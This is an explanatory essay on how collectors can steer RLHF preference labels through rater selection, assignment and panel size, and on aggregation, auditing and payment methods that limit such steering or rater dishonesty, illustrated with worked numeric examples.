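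Some platforms sample certain models more often than others, so those models collect more votes. A model with four times as many votes has a score with half the standard error. If companies receive the votes on their models, the companies whose models appear more often also get more data to learn from.

A developer could select training labels in a similar way. Suppose opinion is evenly divided between short and long answers, and the developer buys four batches of 100 votes. If it keeps only the batch with the most votes for short answers, short answers will have about 55% of its votes on average. This shifts the result much less than discarding single votes would, because large batches vary less.

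Developers can have good reason to discard a batch of labels. Lambert says they should expect to throw out more of the early deliveries because of quality problems. But outsiders rarely see the rejected labels, whereas companies that appear in a public ranking can examine the ranking and object.

### Whether steering would be visible

These accounts show that OpenAI influenced labels by selecting raters who agreed with its researchers and telling them to put helpfulness first, and that it disclosed both practices. They don't document any collector deliberately using panel size or assignment to favour a particular response in training data.

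The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that collectors don't steer labels through rater assignment, because the usual disclosures wouldn't reveal it. Suppose a collector has 40 raters, of whom 16 always prefer short answers and 24 always prefer long ones, and gives every comparison about length to one of the 16. If those comparisons are less than 40% of the work, nobody's workload has to change. Short answers would win every comparison about length, instead of 40% of them under random assignment. The collector could still truthfully report a pool of 40 raters, one rater per comparison and a normal agreement rate measured on a separate shared set of comparisons.

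The summarisation project's website gave each rater a profile, which let the team send different comparisons to different people and so made selective assignment possible. An auditor might detect selective assignment by using a shared pool like the project's. If everyone in the pool, or a random selection of people, judges the shared comparisons, their votes show what random assignment would produce, and the auditor could compare those votes with the labels from single raters.

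Suppose short answers get 40% of the votes on 200 shared comparisons about length and win 60% of 1,000 similar comparisons with one rater each. Even if the auditor counts only one vote per shared comparison, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so a 20-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The auditor would need the individual votes and a record of which comparisons were shared, but not the raters' names. To detect votes the collector discarded, the auditor would also need a complete log that includes rejected judgments.

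## Which aggregation methods protect the labels

An audit can reveal steering only after the collector has gathered the labels. Aggregation methods can limit the damage earlier by how they combine votes. Each protects against a particular problem, such as raters who lie or guess, or a lopsided choice of responses. Most need information that a dataset that records only winners doesn't contain.

### Keeping votes or keeping winners

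The simplest way to avoid inflating consensus is to keep every vote, or at least the share of votes for each response. But because pooled votes follow the Borda count, a response that a majority prefers to each alternative (a Condorcet winner) can still lose, and raters can still gain by voting against their true preferences on other pairs.

Training on majority labels, which Xiao and colleagues call Copeland RLHF, protects the Condorcet winner but discards the size of each majority. It is also less informative when majority preferences form a cycle. Xiao and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, even with three raters, a cycle somewhere among the responses becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

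A collector that stores the votes can combine the two methods later, using the majority winners to decide which response ranks first and the vote shares to measure how strong the preference is.

A developer that also stores the raters' identities can train separate reward models for groups with different tastes. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model matched their preferences 46.9% of the time, and separate models matched them 67.9% of the time. This is weak evidence, because 46.9% is worse than a coin flip and the paper calls one group the majority although all three were the same size. A developer would also have to decide which reward model to use for each user.

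### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues designed a method for raters who lie to influence the finished model. It assumes that each rater values a response by a weighted sum of known features. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, using only that person's comparisons.
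2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, containing the weights that are reasonably consistent with the person's choices. The set is wide for a feature that seldom differed between the responses they compared.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's confidence set and take the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of possible medians.
4. Value each policy, meaning each way the finished model could respond, under the least favourable of these medians. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case value.

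Suppose three raters have these weights:

| | Thoroughness | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Rater 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rater 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If rater 3 pretends to have a warmth weight of 5, the median stays at 0.4. The average would rise from 0.2 to 1.7.

Suppose the developer can choose between two policies. Policy X has a thoroughness of 1 and a warmth of 0.2, while policy Y has 0.6 and 0.8. At the medians, X is worth 0.58 and Y is worth 0.62. But if the data determine the thoroughness weights only to within 0.1 and the warmth weights only to within 0.3, the medians could be as low as 0.4 and 0.1. X is then worth 0.42 and Y only 0.32. The method uses these worst-case values, so it picks X rather than rely on a preference for warmth that the data barely establish.

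Using medians isn't enough to protect the method from dishonest reports. Suppose the estimates are precise, so that honest reports lead to Y. Rater 3 values X at 1.00 and Y at 0.94. If this rater reports a warmth weight of 0, the median for warmth falls to 0 and the method picks X. The lie works because the choice between X and Y involves a trade-off between warmth and thoroughness.

Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the average features of the available policies form a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension for each feature. The developer can then set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. With precise estimates, the best policy sets a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. This amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating.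 In real responses, features can rarely be set independently. For example, a 53-word answer about necklaces can't cover as many factors as a 356-word one.

Even under this assumption, estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the gain from lying is at most √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit. The limit also depends on whether a rater's comparisons are informative about every policy a lie could produce. That is determined only by which comparisons the rater receives, so the collector can change it but raters can't.

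A second bound covers how far the chosen policy falls short of the one with the highest average value across raters. With k raters, and again leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, it is

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

The median term, √(d/k), comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the pool grows. The estimation term, k × √(d/n), comes from errors in the raters' estimated weights, and it grows with the pool because the method takes medians over k confidence sets. The table shows both terms in multiples of √d when each rater makes 1,000 comparisons.

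| Raters | Median term | Estimation term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 3.16 | 3.26 |

Doubling the pool without increasing the estimation term requires four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total. The constants are unknown, so the table doesn't identify the best pool size. It also gives only an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss may not grow with the pool at all.

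The median term relies on the median approaching the average in a large pool, which is reasonable when preferences are roughly symmetric. But if 30% of raters give warmth a weight of 1 and the rest give it 0, the average is 0.3 and the median is 0, no matter how many people take part.

For preference labelling, the method has the practical advantage that it can work with one rater per comparison, provided that each rater judges many comparisons and the collector records who gave each label. But its guarantees cover only scores that are weighted sums of known features. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear scores and restricted sets of policies to future work, and language models involve both.

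### Weighting raters by their reliability

Many collectors worry less about lies than about mistakes, and would like to give more weight to raters who make few of them. Dawid and Skene developed the classic method for this to deal with errors in clinical data about patients. It estimates the right answers and the raters' reliability together, by alternating between two steps:

1. Use the current estimates of reliability to calculate how likely each response is to be the right one.
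2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate how often each rater is right.

The collector can start from majority votes and repeat the steps until the estimates stop changing. The full method allows a rater's error rate to depend on the right answer. For two responses shown in random order, one error rate per rater is usually enough.

Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses response A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

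(0.9 / 0.1) ÷ (0.6 / 0.4)² = 9 ÷ 2.25 = 4

A is therefore right with probability 80%, although it lost the vote 2–1. Taking logarithms turns this calculation into a weighted vote, in which a rater with reliability r has a weight of ln(r / (1 − r)). The 90% rater's weight is 2.20 and each 60% rater's is 0.41, so the 90% rater can outvote five 60% raters.

This calculation is right when raters make independent mistakes about a question with one correct answer. In the CIFAR-10 simulation described earlier, Dawid-Skene had lower error than majority voting. When raters differ in taste, the same calculation can count a rater's minority view as evidence of incompetence.

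Suppose a collector measures reliability with 30 comparisons that have reference answers. Every rater gets 18 of the 20 clear comparisons right. The other ten concern length, and the reference answer is always the shorter response. A rater who likes short answers matches nine of these and scores 27 out of 30, or 90%. A rater who likes long answers matches none and scores 18, or 60%. The two raters are equally careful, but the one who likes short answers has more than five times the weight of the other.

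If 40% of the pool prefer short answers and everyone votes by taste, short answers would win 35% of labels from random panels of three with equal votes. With these weights, a single supporter outvotes the rest of the panel, so short answers win 78% of labels from panels of three and 92% from panels of five. Whoever writes the reference answers can therefore change which answers win without removing any raters or votes.

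Leaving out the reference answers removes that power, but the pool's majority then becomes the standard for weighting raters. Raters who often disagree with the majority receive low weights, even on panels where they outnumber the others. Dawid-Skene also needs raters to judge overlapping comparisons, because with one rater per comparison there are no disagreements from which to estimate reliability.

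### Limiting the influence of each rater

A median can't protect a label from an extreme score if only one person scores the response, because that score is the median. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Robust Sparse Voting* for platforms where each person scores a small fraction of very many items, so some items may have no honest score.

They require that removing any one rater changes each item's result by at most a chosen amount L. It follows that ten dishonest raters can move a result by at most 10L. Neither the mean nor the median satisfies this condition. Their replacement for the median picks the value z that minimises

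z² / (2L) + the sum of |z − score| over everyone who scored the item

Without the z² term, the result would be an ordinary median. The z² term pulls the result towards zero, the neutral score, and each rater can move it away from zero by at most L. If L is 1 and everyone who scores a response gives it 10, the result is 1 with one rater, 5 with five raters, and 10 with ten.

Raters also use scales differently, so Allouah and colleagues built a larger algorithm, Mehestan, that puts raters' scores on a common scale before combining them. In their example, one group scores the first three of four items −3, −2 and 0, while another scores the last three 0, 4 and 6. Both groups scored items two and three, which are 2 points apart for the first group and 4 for the second, so the second group spreads its scores twice as widely. Stretching each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 wouldn't work, because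 the two groups scored different items.

Mehestan provably respects the influence limit and recovers preferences that all raters share, if enough people score each item. The tighter the limit, the more people it needs. The paper's formula for a sufficient number is

(8 / L) × (largest difference in true scores / smallest non-zero difference)²

In the four-item example, the true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2, so the ratio is 4 and the formula gives 128/L raters per item, which is 1,280 when L is 0.1. Fewer may be enough in practice, but panels of three or five are far too small for the theorem to cover.

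Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 voters and 300 items. Compared with no limit, setting L to 0.1 made the results much less vulnerable to malicious voters and only slightly worse when all voters were honest. But when each voter scored very few items, too few voters had scored the same items, so Mehestan did worse than a simpler method that rescaled each voter's scores separately and then took medians.

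The guarantee covers only unanimous preferences, which is its main gap for preference labels. Allouah and colleagues suspect that no method that limits each rater's influence can always recover a preference that only a majority shares. They also leave open whether raters could gain by lying within the limit. Because the limit applies to each rater, a collector that recruits 50 like-minded people has 50 times the influence of a single rater.

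### Giving credit for agreement across groups

Community Notes, which attaches user-written notes to posts on the social network X, protects against like-minded voters differently. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes how the Community Notes model splits each rating into parts that reflect how generous the rater is, how well the rater's outlook matches the note's slant, and how good the note is after allowing for both. The system selects notes with high estimated quality, which usually requires good ratings from people who tend to disagree.

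The same idea could apply to model responses. Suppose 60% of raters belong to one camp and 40% to another. The larger camp rates response X 0.9 on average and the smaller camp rates it 0.1, while both rate response Y 0.55. X has the higher overall average, 0.58 against 0.55. But if the aggregation model treats the camps as equal and opposite, it estimates X's quality at 0.50, so Y wins. Recruiting more people from the larger camp until it makes up 80% of the pool would raise X's average to 0.74 but leave its estimated quality at 0.50.

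This makes the result less sensitive to which raters are recruited, at least along the divide that the model has found. The method needs many raters with overlapping sets of items to estimate that divide, and it misses a small group whose objections don't follow the main split. It also builds in a view of fairness, since a developer that wants the more popular response has no reason to prefer Y.

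### Reducing the effect of near-copies

Besides deciding who votes and how, a collector can change the result by choosing which responses raters compare. When votes are pooled, a response scores higher for beating many others, even if those others are nearly identical.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, pooled votes put B ahead of A by seven wins to six. Suppose the collector adds three near-copies of B and five people again judge every pair. A beats each version of B by 3–2, which brings its total to 15 wins. B gets two wins against A, five against C and about 2.5 against each of its three copies, for a total of about 14.5. A now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

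Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prevent this by giving less weight to responses that resemble others in the dataset. They represent each response as a point in a space of possible responses. A response's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

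They illustrate the weights with points in a square:

| Point | Weight before | Weight after adding a near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

Most of the original's weight moves to the copy. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other two points lose little weight. In the A, B and C example, if B and its copies together had the weight that B had alone, B would return to first place. The method therefore undoes the effect of the copies but keeps the Borda-style ranking, so the majority's favourite still does not come first.

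Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a sufficiently close copy of a response hardly changes the scores under the weighted method, provided that similar responses have similar value to every rater and the votes match the population's preferences on each pair. They also ran a small test in which a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. Standard training scored romance highest on the original dataset and art highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted method, the average scores for the three topics barely changed.

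They caution that the test doesn't show how common such imbalances are in real data. The method also depends on a good measure of similarity. Software that compares texts may rate two answers as almost identical when one recommends 5 mg of a drug and the other 50 mg, even if only one of those doses is safe. The collector chooses this measure and so gains some influence over which responses count.

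### Checking raters and paying them for care

Weighting votes does not give raters a reason to pay attention. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how a company could estimate the share of comparisons a rater judges carefully, when the rater guesses on the rest. The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons. This works badly on matters of taste, because careful raters also disagree with the expert. If careful raters and the expert each choose the long answer 60% of the time, they agree on 52% of comparisons, while a rater who guesses agrees with the expert on 50%.

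Liu and colleagues suggest showing raters some comparisons twice and checking whether they give the same answer. A rater with unusual but consistent tastes passes this check. The table applies their formulas to distinguishing a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
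|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, opinion split 60/40 | 52% | 51.6% | About 170,000 |
| Expert, opinion split 90/10 | 82% | 75.6% | About 440 |
| Repeats, careful raters 90% consistent | 90% | 82% | About 200 |

Liu and colleagues also estimated how many of each rater's labels an expert would have to check in four real preference datasets. Even with an ideal test that uses the exact split of opinion on every comparison, the number was 100 to 500 for three of the datasets. It was far lower for Skywork's dataset because most of its comparisons have a clear favourite. A company that could afford to check several hundred of the 1,000 labels a rater produces each week could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

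Repeated questions are also an imperfect check on raters, because careless raters may not guess at random and careful raters may not have firm preferences. Someone who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent without reading either one. A careful rater with no firm view, who has a 60% chance of choosing the longer response each time, gives the same answer twice only 52% of the time.

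A company can then tie pay to the results. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to the number of checks passed. They measure how much worse off the company is than if it could observe care directly. With n checks, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay and to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. Four times as many checks cut the loss to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a bonus. No contract improves on the 1/n rate.

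The difference comes from how the two schemes reward a little extra care. Suppose a rater earns a dollar for each consistent answer on 100 repeats, and is 90% consistent when careful and 50% consistent otherwise. Being careful on 90% of the repeats instead of 80% earns four more dollars on average, and so does being careful on 60% instead of 50%. With a threshold bonus, extra care pays only if the rater is near the threshold.

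These schemes can cost careless raters money, but they don't discourage a rater who wants to influence the model. That rater can read everything closely, give the same false vote both times and collect full pay.

### Paying raters according to one another's answers

Peer prediction replaces the expert with another rater, so some comparisons need at least two raters. A simple reward for agreement would encourage raters to guess what the majority thinks. A better scheme pays two raters for matching on a shared comparison and deducts the rate at which their answers match on different comparisons. This removes the reward for agreement unrelated to the responses.

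Suppose the collector decides at random which response appears first and shows both raters the same order. Each careful rater picks the better response 80% of the time. The table compares how often two raters both choose "first" or both choose "second".

| What both raters do | Match on the same comparison | Match on different comparisons | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 0 |
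| Always choose the first response | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Judge carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always choose the longer response | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The scheme pays nothing for guessing or for always clicking the same button. However, it pays raters more for a shared shortcut, such as judging by length, than for careful judgment, because they agree more easily on length than on quality. A careful rater whose partner guesses also earns nothing on average, so no rater has a reason to be careful alone.

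The scheme can penalize honest answers to questions of taste. If 60% of people prefer long answers, a rater who honestly chooses the short one matches a random partner 40% of the time and has an expected reward of −0.10. Choosing the long answer would raise the expected reward to 0.10. Peer prediction therefore suits questions with a correct answer better than questions about what people like.

The collector doesn't have to pay for two votes on every comparison. A shared pool like the one in OpenAI's summarisation project would provide enough overlap for such a scheme. Raters shouldn't be able to tell which comparisons are shared, or they could save their effort for those.

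### Votes that nobody collected

All these methods use only the votes collected. Suppose 60% of the pool prefers long answers, but a collector sends every comparison about length to people who like short ones. The panels will agree, repeated votes will match and the fitted preferences will be precise, but no formula can recover the majority's preference from those votes.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover a population's average preference from vote shares alone, even with unlimited data and only two raters. Suppose the long answer gets 60% of the votes. The two raters might each choose it 60% of the time, which gives an average score gap of 0.41. Or one might choose it almost always, with a gap of 20, and the other 20% of the time, which gives an average gap of 9.3. Keeping each person's votes separate would distinguish the two cases.

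The remaining protection must come from how the collector gathers the votes. It can fix the panel size before voting starts and give the plan to someone outside the company. This prevents it from stopping when its favourite leads, or from using small panels only where its favourite is unpopular. To save money by stopping early, it can include a stopping rule in the plan that treats both responses alike. A fixed size isn't enough if the collector can discard a whole panel and convene another. If 40% of raters support the short answer, a single retry raises its chance of winning a panel of five from 32% to 53%.

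Random assignment prevents the collector from choosing who sits on which panel. In the earlier example, six of 50 raters could decide all 40 labels about length if the collector placed three of them on every panel. If the collector instead draws panels of five at random, each panel has a less than 1% chance of including three or more of the six, so on average they would control fewer than one of the 40 labels.

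Assignment by choice can distort labels even when nobody is trying to steer the result. Allouah and colleagues note that in scientific peer review, papers tend to go to reviewers with related expertise, and some reviewers prefer strong papers while others look for easy rejections. Whether a paper is accepted can then depend on whether its reviewers are habitually harsh. Comparisons about medicine or law also need qualified raters, but the collector can publish the qualifications and draw at random from everyone who meets them, although random assignment doesn't correct a biased pool.

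Releasing the individual votes lets other people apply a different aggregation method or look for signs of steering. Cheng and colleagues argue that benchmark datasets should routinely include noisy labels, because users can always clean them later. Their example is a collection of skin images in which doctors' consensus determined which lesions were harmless, but the published data don't show where the doctors disagreed. They also prove that no method given only majority labels can avoid the slower improvement, so better software can't make up for the missing votes. A useful release would include the order of the votes, the rejected judgments and a code in place of each rater's name, although a long voting history may still identify someone.

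An outside auditor can test whether the rater pool is biased, which the published votes can't show, by recruiting people independently and asking them to judge a sample of the same comparisons. If screening has raised support for short answers from 40% to 50%, about 400 single votes from each pool, on separate comparisons, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would need to choose the sample, because a collector could offer only comparisons on which its raters agreed with everyone else.
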